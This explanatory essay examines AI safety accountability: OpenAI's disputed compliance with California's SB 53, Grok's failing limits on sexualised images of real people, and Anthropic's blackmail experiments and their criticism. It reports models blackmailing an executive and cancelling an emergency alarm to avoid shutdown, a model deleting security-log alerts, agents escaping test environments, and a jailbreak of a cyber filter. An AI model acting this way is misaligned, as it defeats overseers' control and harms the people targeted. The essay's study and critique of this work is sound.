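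The Midas Project took this to mean that every model rated High needs the safeguards, and saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI replied that a model needs the safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had already taken this position on launch day in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

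The risk column supports OpenAI because its description of how a model could get around the company's sandboxing or monitoring begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The framework also directs staff to choose safeguards by working out how the risk could arise. A model without autonomy could not cause harm in this way.

The safeguards column supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI states there that safeguards against misuse are required only for external deployment, but it states no condition about autonomy. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Stein-Perlman read the clause much as the Midas Project later did, listing misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating, though he added "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had backed SB 53, said on X that the criteria did not look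 ambiguous to him.

The Midas Project's reading is more natural for the column that lists the duties, but OpenAI's is tenable for the row as a whole. Stein-Perlman's "probably" suggests that the reading was in doubt before OpenAI had any reason to question it.

Nolan's report links the missing safeguards to the model's release, but the clause is about use inside OpenAI, so the complaint also depends on whether OpenAI had deployed the model internally on a large scale. The system card describes a "large-scale monitoring system" that covers all internal use of Codex through the company's standard software. This suggests wide use, but OpenAI did not disclose how many employees were using GPT-5.3-Codex.

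### Whether the model lacked autonomy

Even on OpenAI's own reading, the company needed grounds for believing that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts had confirmed the result, including its Safety Advisory Group, the committee of OpenAI leaders that recommends safeguards. But in the system card, the company acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

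The other evidence in the card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks and its predecessor completed 8, although one success in 16 tries counted as a pass. OpenAI wrote that these results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the problems in a test by the security company Irregular that required it to plan and carry out attacks in several stages.

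OpenAI's definitions also overlap. A model can reach High by automating a cyberattack from start to finish, and OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. A model that can do so without human direction has long-range autonomy by OpenAI's definition, so it is hard to dismiss the possibility that GPT-5.3-Codex has long-range autonomy while leaving open that it can automate an attack.

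OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model's cyber capability was High, but assumed that it was, as a precaution. It did not take the same precaution with long-range autonomy, for which it also had no evidence, and assumed that the model lacked this ability. Assuming that the model had it would have required safeguards that OpenAI did not have ready. The company reviewed internal sessions only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

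An appendix to the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. This helps OpenAI, because a model's lack of autonomy could satisfy the clause even on the Midas Project's reading. But the evidence named in the appendix for that claim is a set of long-range autonomy evaluations showing that the model cannot act alone, and OpenAI said it did not have robust versions of those evaluations.

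Apollo Research tested a near-final version of the model and found low rates of covert deception, but more skill at sabotage than in any model it had previously evaluated. Apollo warned that such gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI's argument about autonomy is one of these arguments. In one of OpenAI's simulated attacks, the model found a key to the network's security log and deleted the alerts it had set off. OpenAI had told it to attack, so the deletion is evidence of skill, not bad intent, but disabling a monitor is the danger described in the risk column.

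Together, the documents give the Midas Project a good case under the clause as written. They do not show that GPT-5.3-Codex misbehaved inside OpenAI, and the company said its monitoring suggested the model had a low tendency to misbehave.

### How SB 53 makes a promise binding

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, covers companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, including publishing a safety framework for catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company escapes oversight, which is the subject of the disputed clause.

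With each new model, the company must also publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

A company was always free to write a safety framework and ignore it. Under SB 53 a large developer can be liable in two ways:

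- **Breaking the framework.** The company does not do what its published framework requires.
- **Misleading the public.** The company makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its framework. The law makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

The good-faith exception applies only to statements. OpenAI explained its reading of the clause on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. That would help it against a charge of misleading the public, but less against a charge of breaking the framework, because a court would have to decide what the clause required. Good faith might still reduce the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is.

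The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Only California's attorney general can sue for it. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have announced an action under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex.

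Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". Under SB 53, a company chooses its own rules, and the state can punish it for breaking them but not for choosing weak ones. For example, OpenAI disclosed in the system card that the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak against the model's cyber filter in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries, the jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still judged the safeguards sufficient. Because the framework leaves that judgement to the company, an attorney general would find it hard to call the release a violation.

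### What a watchdog can prove

The Midas Project was able to establish from public documents what OpenAI had promised and what it later admitted in the system card about its monitoring and its autonomy tests. A less candid company would have been harder to accuse, so a law about transparency gives companies a reason to disclose less.

The watchdog group could not find out how widely OpenAI used the model internally, what the Safety Advisory Group saw, or whether an unpublished safeguards report existed. California may have some of this information. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so a watchdog cannot read them.

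A missing document is easier to prove than a missing safeguard, and the Midas Project's next complaint was about missing documents.

### A new framework and a second complaint

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its framework under SB 53. This document has no equivalent of the disputed clause. OpenAI wrote only that its process covers internal deployment "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. Keeping two documents is reasonable because the Preparedness Framework deals with harm to thousands of people and the California threshold is far lower. OpenAI (2026) also said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

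However, the change probably matters in law. If the attorney general accepts the new document as OpenAI's only framework under SB 53, breaking the older clause after May would no longer violate the framework. The state could still act if OpenAI made misleading claims about following it.

The new document divides models into three risk tiers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September the Midas Project alleged three violations of SB 53. OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied with the law, and pointed to the risk findings in its system cards.

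Forlini reported that OpenAI had committed to assigning every new model a tier in each of four categories. The document is looser than that. OpenAI promised to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it defined none for harmful manipulation, one of the four. It also promised to publish "details" of its assessments, without specifying the tiers. The allegation is stronger for some categories than for others:

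| Category | What OpenAI published under the Preparedness Framework | Strength of the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | A rating, with High and Critical defined almost exactly like tiers 2 and 3 | Weak, since readers can work out the tier |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | A rating for biology and chemistry, again with closely matching definitions | Weak for biology and chemistry |
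| Harmful manipulation | No rating | Weak, since the new document defines no tiers |
| Loss of control | No rating for the category as a whole | Strong |

OpenAI wrote without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and likelihood of harm from loss of control. SB 53 requires the report on each model to include a summary of such assessments. OpenAI either made the assessments and did not publish them or did not make them, and its reply to Fortune does not make clear which.

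OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's global affairs team wrote in August 2026 that the law should go further. But an expert told the magazine that stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

The same month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, it still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. It does not appear to have published new wording for the disputed clause since then. In practice, it has gone beyond its February position by requiring the monitoring of written reasoning described above for all its most capable models.

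### Reporting duties in the EU

OpenAI's new document also serves as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. METR (2025) published a template for a framework under the code, with headings for outside assessors, model reports, serious incidents and public documentation.

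Under the code, regulators see much more than the public does. A company gives the European Commission's AI Office its framework and a detailed report on each model. It publishes summaries of these only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken its safeguards if made public. The AI Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential.

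| | SB 53 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Public documents | Framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary |
| Confidential documents | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk, to a state office | Full framework and model reports, to the AI Office |
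| Enforcement | California's attorney general | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Midas Project could not have made its September complaint from public European documents alone, because an assessment missing from them might be in a report that only the AI Office can read. However, the AI Office can compare a company's public summary with the full report, and the Commission can fine a company that gives it misleading information in response to a request. OpenAI says it will update a model's report if, for example, a serious incident undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable, but the public might never learn of such an update.

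The European system is therefore better for checking whether a safeguard exists, as long as officials actually do so, while California's makes it easier for outsiders to notice when a company contradicts itself.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

Laws against deception are older and broader than either set of AI rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against a company whose statements or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. It can act on a promise made in a blog post or an advertisement, even if the company left that promise out of its safety framework.

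This test works better for claims about products than for claims about internal research. Few people choose a chatbot because of a table entry on internal deployment, so the FTC would struggle to show that the disputed clause affected consumers' choices. A general assurance that the company tests its models safely might be easier to challenge.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Technology executives had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House the day before the confirmation (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

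The FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026). It reportedly also planned to seek information from METR, which has studied both companies' models. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and implies no finding. As of December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have accused either company of deception.

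Subpoenas could produce evidence the Midas Project lacked, including internal test results and records of which safeguards were running. That evidence might not become public, because the FTC can close an investigation without releasing what it collected.

### The states against OpenAI

In a letter of 4 August, soon after the July incidents, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote on behalf of several states that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its testing environment was "secure and isolated" as described, and that in fact it was not.

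California sued on 16 November in San Francisco, as reported by Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisance, and not SB 53. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes these allegations, among others:

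- OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed safeguards and missed signs that its agents had escaped.
- It did not comply with its own internal policies.
- It told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

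No court has ruled on these allegations. The figure of 80 would be the most informative if accurate, because the state says it comes from OpenAI. But it means little without a definition of "lost control", which could cover anything from a blocked connection to an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

OpenAI had already said in July that it left the safeguards off on purpose for the test. OpenAI can point out that it told the public in its February system card that its internal monitoring could not prevent harm. The state can answer that OpenAI therefore knew about the weakness five months before the intrusion and went on testing more capable models.

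Bonta's claim about the subpoenas matters beyond this case because only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the attorney general can see records that a watchdog cannot. If a company can hold back those records for months, the state has to rely on much the same public documents as the Midas Project. A court can order OpenAI to hand over more records, but that may take longer than the few months between one leading model and the next.

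Eight state attorneys general have reportedly sued OpenAI in a separate case over its statements about ChatGPT's safety. Deception law fits that case more easily because the case concerns what a company told its product's users. The states would still have to prove that particular statements were misleading, which would require OpenAI's internal evidence about how ChatGPT behaved.

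## Grok's limits on images of real people, tested by reporters

Journalists can test some safeguards themselves. The Wall Street Journal needed internal documents to learn about OpenAI's watermark, but anyone with an account can ask a public chatbot for something its developer says it will refuse. Reporters did this in January 2026 with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, just after Musk's social network X announced limits on sexualised images of real people. Several newsrooms found that Grok would still make such images.

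Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures posted on the network. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated from a sample that by the end of 8 January Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), from a later case against the companies, quotes these figures. Fortune (2026) reported that a European Commission spokesman called the images "illegal" and "appalling".

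### What X and xAI promised

On 14 January X's safety team announced measures against "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) quotes this promise and two others made the same day. The companies' lawyers described broader limits in a letter of 6 March and said these had applied since at least 20 January.

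| Date | Limit | Product | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | No editing of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users | The Grok account on X | All |
| 14 January | Only paying users can create or edit images | The Grok account on X | All |
| 14 January | No images of people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | Grok and X | Only where such images are illegal |
| 20 January, according to the March letter | Strict limits on images of real people in revealing clothing | The Grok account, the Grok feature inside X, and grok.com | All |

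The main promise of 14 January covered only the Grok account that people address in public posts on X. The Washington Times (2026) made this clear by referring to "the X version" of Grok. Bloomberg's headline, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), suggested that the block covered every version.

X did not name the countries where it would apply the third limit. In Britain, sharing an intimate image of someone without consent was already illegal, but creating or requesting one became illegal only on 6 February, according to Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator. So a reporter in London who got Grok to make such an image in January did not necessarily show that X had broken its promise.

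### The newsrooms' tests

On the evening of the announcement, reporters for The Verge used a free account in the Grok app to make revealing images of a person, according to techyes' copy of their article, *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses*. Two days later, The Guardian reported that it had used Grok to turn photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them undressing to bikinis. The newspaper was also able to post such a video on X, where anyone with an account could see it within seconds.

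Both tests found serious gaps, though neither clearly contradicted X's wording. The Verge had used the app instead of the account on X, and X had promised to stop image editing but had not mentioned videos.

Reuters ran a larger test and published it on 3 February as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters, six men and three women in the US and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and invented stories in which the subject was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results:

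- From 14 to 16 January, Grok made sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases the reporter had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the images would be used to degrade the person.
- On 27 and 28 January, Grok did so in response to 29 of 43 prompts (67%).

The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok produced neither. They sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all declined. X and xAI did not address Reuters' detailed questions. xAI repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies."

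Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexualised images in such large numbers. This is some evidence that X had largely kept its narrower promise, even though the chatbot still complied with most of the reporters' requests.

### What the counts can establish

The reporters used plain-language prompts with no elaborate jailbreak, and 74 of the 98 prompts produced sexualised images. That is enough, without statistical analysis, to conclude that any limits xAI had placed on the version they used were failing badly in late January.

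xAI may still have had a safeguard. Grok failed to produce the requested image in 24 cases, and in seven of them it returned a message that the request was inappropriate. In others it gave an error message, did not answer, or showed a different and apparently artificial person. A filter may have caused some of these failures and ordinary malfunctions the rest.

Reuters said it could not determine whether the fall from 82% to 67% came from a change in the model, a change in policy or chance. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* printed both counts but left out this caution. Even if Grok had not changed, two samples of this size would differ by that much at least one time in ten. The real uncertainty is greater because the prompts were not independent. One London reporter sent a series of increasingly humiliating requests about the same colleague, and a model that has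 complied once in a conversation may be more likely to comply again.

xAI may also have changed Grok between the two rounds. Reuters had first asked for comment five days before the second round, so the company had some warning. The March letter dates the broader limits to 20 January at the latest, which also falls between the rounds. If that date is right, Grok made the 29 images of the second round after xAI had supposedly restricted both grok.com and the Grok feature inside X. Those images contradict the letter unless they came from the standalone app, which the letter did not mention. The Independent does not say which version the reporters used or whether they had free or paid accounts.

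The rival chatbots refused every request, which is good evidence that Grok was much worse but weaker evidence that the rivals' safeguards work. If the reporters sent 43 prompts to a chatbot that complies with one such request in a hundred, it would still refuse all of them about 65% of the time. People who want these images can try far more often than a newsroom does and keep changing the wording.

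Later coverage can also make an old test look new. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated Reuters' finding in the past tense but didn't give its date. The story also mentioned new restrictions on Grok, so a reader could easily have thought Reuters had tested those restrictions.

### A single video in a Dutch court

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two X companies in February. In a letter of 6 March, the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could make intimate images of real people without their consent. On 9 March, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a sexualised video, and Grok did not check whether he had consented.

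The companies' lawyers asked Offlimits which account and tool it had used, and for the exact prompts, dates and results. A reader needs the same details to judge a newsroom's test. After Offlimits sent examples, the companies repeated its prompts and reported that the Grok feature inside X refused them.

The judge found that this did not remove the doubt, and that seems right. If a prompt works two times in three, as in Reuters' second round, a single repeat will fail one time in three. A refusal inside X is weak evidence about the standalone app, and the judge noted that the companies' measures did not seem to cover the app. The companies had also conceded during the case that nobody could guarantee complete compliance.

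Offlimits needed only one video because the companies had made a categorical claim. If xAI had said that Grok refused 95% of such requests, Offlimits would have needed a large sample to show the figure was wrong.

Product tests are least useful for checking safeguards for children. The companies told the court that they had not tried prompts specifying a minor's age because the law prohibits it. Journalists face similar limits. In Britain, for example, possessing a sexual image of a child is a crime even if the image is computer-generated.

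On 26 March the judge banned xAI from making undressed images of people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. The judge also barred the X companies from offering Grok on X while Grok violates those bans. Each of the three companies risks a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. xAI must also tell Offlimits in writing how it has complied, under threat of a fine, but the order does not require it to publish that account.

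*Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) described the 9 March test as a courtroom demonstration. But according to the judgment, the hearing was on 12 March, and Offlimits submitted screenshots of a video it had already made.

### What regulators did

Some officials responded to X's announcement before anyone had confirmed that the limits worked. Ofcom called it "a welcome development" but continued the investigation it had begun on 12 January. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The European Commission said it would assess the changes carefully, and on 26 January it opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

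On the day Reuters published its test, the regulator Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with one another or find through a search. The country's privacy regulator, whose powers cover personal data, opened its own investigation into X and xAI the same day.

Ofcom then ran its own tests. According to its *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated), its researchers planned to examine X and the version of Grok on X in February and March 2026, using accounts that Ofcom controlled. Ofcom can combine such tests with X's internal records, because X must by law answer its information requests accurately and completely. Ofcom does not appear to have published the results.

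Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding and said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The Commission's investigation was also still undecided on 3 December. That day, Vergnolle (2026) criticised X's risk reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. None of X's three reports so far had assessed Grok, and one had called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the same week.

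On 23 November, the US states of Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and the former xAI companies, which SpaceX now owns, alleging that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results from Grok shortly before the state sued. X's safety team replied that users had deliberately got around the safeguards and that the company had since tightened them. New Mexico has also sued, naming Musk himself as a defendant, MadRobot reported on 1 December in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). All three cases are unresolved.

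None of these authorities appears to have based a decision on Reuters' counts. The Dutch judge listed The Guardian's test among the facts of the case but relied on Offlimits' test.

### xAI's promises of May 2025

xAI had already promised closer supervision of Grok after an earlier failure. On 14 May 2025 somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok account on X. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before users write to it. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that xAI would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and prevent employees from changing them without review. The company also promised a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems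 had missed.

Outsiders could check xAI's promise to publish its prompts. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, xAI put prompts on GitHub, where anyone can read them. But only xAI can confirm that its servers use the same text, and a company can also run image filters that do not appear in a system prompt.

Outsiders cannot observe xAI's monitoring team. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* described it as already in place, whereas IT-Online reported that xAI was still "putting in place" the team. Vergnolle cites a later Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees, so a team of that size could not have done the monitoring alone. xAI may have assigned other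 staff, but an outsider would need its staffing records to check.

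## The blackmail experiments in the press and under academic criticism

In May and June 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models had blackmailed a fictional executive to stop him from shutting them down. Unlike most claims covered so far, this is a claim of danger. Anthropic released the code for its main experiments, so anyone with access to the models could repeat those experiments.

### How the scenario works

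An early version of the blackmail experiment appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's researchers had the model act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it emails saying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values.

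The scenario left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The card covered all this in three short paragraphs, without the full prompts or the number of runs.

In June, Anthropic published the full study, *Agentic Misalignment*, as a blog post with a long appendix. The company uses the term for cases where a model deliberately harms the organisation it works for, without instructions to do so, because it faces replacement or cannot otherwise reach its goal. In the first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 controlled a desktop computer as "Alex", an agent that handled email for a company called Summit Bridge. Alex read that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, would wipe it at 5 p.m. It then found emails about Johnson's affair and sent him a message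 that hinted at the affair.

The researchers then turned the scenario into text so that they could run it hundreds of times on 16 models from several companies. They varied two pressures on the model:

- **Replacement.** The emails state that another model will take over later the same day.
- **Conflicting goals.** The instructions give the model a goal, usually to serve American interests, and the emails show the company turning towards a global outlook.

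The scenario also closed off the alternatives to blackmail. Colleagues had already tried and failed to change Johnson's mind, the chief executive could not be reached, and the people next in line for Johnson's job agreed with him. Anthropic said it had revised the prompts repeatedly to make Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. The resulting rates describe how models respond to a scenario built to produce blackmail, not how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Anthropic said it knew of no case of blackmail in ordinary use.

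### The rates and what changed them

Each model went through each scenario 100 times. In a separate scenario, the model worked for a military contractor, and a rival company asked it for secret blueprints. The table gives the results for 11 of the 16 models.

| Model | Blackmail, both pressures | Blackmail, replacement only | Leaked blueprints, conflicting goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
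| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

A model's rate of misbehaviour depends on the scenario and the prompt. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero when the researchers removed its assigned goal, while Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs. Qwen3 almost never blackmailed but usually leaked the blueprints. Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed in 12% of runs, but only after a small addition to the prompt.

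Other changes mattered as much. With neither pressure present, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in one of Llama 4 Maverick's 100 runs. Telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. A similar ban on disclosing confidential information cut leaks only from 96% to 75% when both pressures were present. Opus 4 leaked in 84% of runs when its assigned goal was to protect individual autonomy, but in only 2% when it was to put ethical principles first.

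Anthropic also built a scenario it called "extremely contrived", in which Johnson is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the model can cancel the automatic call for help. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the call in 94% of runs and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. The researchers left out models that cancelled it in more than 1% of runs when the scenario gave them no reason to let Johnson die, since those models had probably misunderstood the situation.

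### From the study to the headlines

Several news reports included the most important caveat, that the model had no good alternative. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, which covered the system card in May, explained that the model could only choose between blackmail and replacement, and that it preferred ethical means when they were available. It also quoted Anthropic's description of such extreme responses as "rare and difficult to elicit". Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived". When the full study came out in June, Fortune (2025) again reported that Anthropic had limited the models' choices.

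Headlines were less accurate. Entrepreneur's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* presented a result about a fictional engineer as a prediction about the reader, although the article itself described the fictional company. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) was more accurate, because a test like this can show that a model is able to do something but not that it is likely to.

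The differences between models were easier to miss. Fortune's June article gave DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate, although four models had blackmailed in 15% of runs or fewer. Anthropic's post made this mistake easy, because the chart near the top shows only five models, all at 79% or above, and the full chart comes much further down. VentureBeat led with the 96% figure and wrote that the models "deliberately chose harmful actions". Anthropic had similarly attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning".

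One of the boldest statements came from Aengus Lynch, a researcher who became the study's first author. The BBC quoted his post: "We see blackmail across all frontier models - regardless of what goals they're given." A month later, the published results showed no blackmail by Llama 4 Maverick under the main prompt and none by GPT-4.1 without an assigned goal.

Researchers have also retold the study inaccurately. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a preprint about AI agents that cover up fraud and violent crime, describes the server-room scenario as one where the model fails to report the emergency. The alarm was actually automatic, and the harmful choice was to cancel it, which is worse than failing to report an emergency.

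### The comparison with ape language

In July 2025, Summerfield, Luettgau and ten colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised the wider research on AI "scheming" in *Lessons from a Chimp*. A model schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers treated such moments as evidence of language, but they did not work out how often a suitable pair of signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had similar hopes for a chimpanzee called Nim, but then went through the recordings and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange. Funding for the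 field dried up after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues see four similar faults in research on scheming: it relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in language that implies beliefs and desires. They add that most of the papers come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community that expects very powerful AI soon. They do not argue that scheming is impossible, and they say some of their criticisms do not apply to every paper.

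The charge of relying on anecdotes applies more to the system card than to the June study. The card included one percentage and a short description. For the June study, Anthropic reported 100 runs per model in each condition and released the code. The study's conclusions do not depend on the vivid messages it quotes from Alex.

The June study also had controls. The models behaved almost perfectly with both pressures removed, so the pressures must have caused the blackmail in that setting. But the study lacked a comparison with a more natural scenario, and Summerfield and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the models would have behaved the same way in "a less contrived scenario". They are less fair when they write that the researchers "admit" in supplementary materials to having ruled out other ways of reaching the goal. Anthropic explained this in the main text and repeated it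 among the limitations.

Summerfield and colleagues make a stronger point about theory. If a model is instructed to put American interests first, and blackmail is the only way to do so, it may just be following instructions. They would find that much less worrying than a model that forms harmful goals of its own. This explanation fits GPT-4.1 well, since it stopped blackmailing when the goal was removed, but it fits Opus 4 less well because that model continued without one.

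The wording of the prompt may still have cued the model, as Nim's trainers cued him. In an online discussion of the study, a critic tested this by rewriting the scenario as an ordinary business decision, in which a company switches one product feature from Opus 4 to an OpenAI model. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in only one of 30 runs, but it often told other employees about the affair, and it accepted the change in only about half the runs. The critic then deleted an instruction to analyse what the situation implied for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. In ten runs of one rewritten version, the model no longer reasoned about its own survival. Deleting the same instruction from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail. These tests were small and informal, but they suggest that one innocuous sentence can determine the outcome in a realistic setting, and that the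 original scenario contains other cues.

Summerfield and colleagues object to the wording of Anthropic's statement that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. Anthropic's later research gives this comparison some support. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related sabotage scenario when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude, and the AI in the blackmail study was named Alex. But a model that plays a part can still cause harm, as when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real organisation it mistook for part of a simulation.

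The remark about overlapping authors still holds. Lynch also led a follow-up in 2026, and Samuel Bowman of Anthropic is an author of both that paper and the company's follow-up. Shared authorship does not make the results wrong, and Anthropic reported that its newest model had tied for the highest blackmail rate, which is some evidence against commercial bias. But Summerfield and colleagues were worried about researchers who expect to find dangerous AI, and a high rate for Claude is not evidence against that bias. One author of Lynch's follow-up works at the UK AI Security Institute, the critics' own employer.

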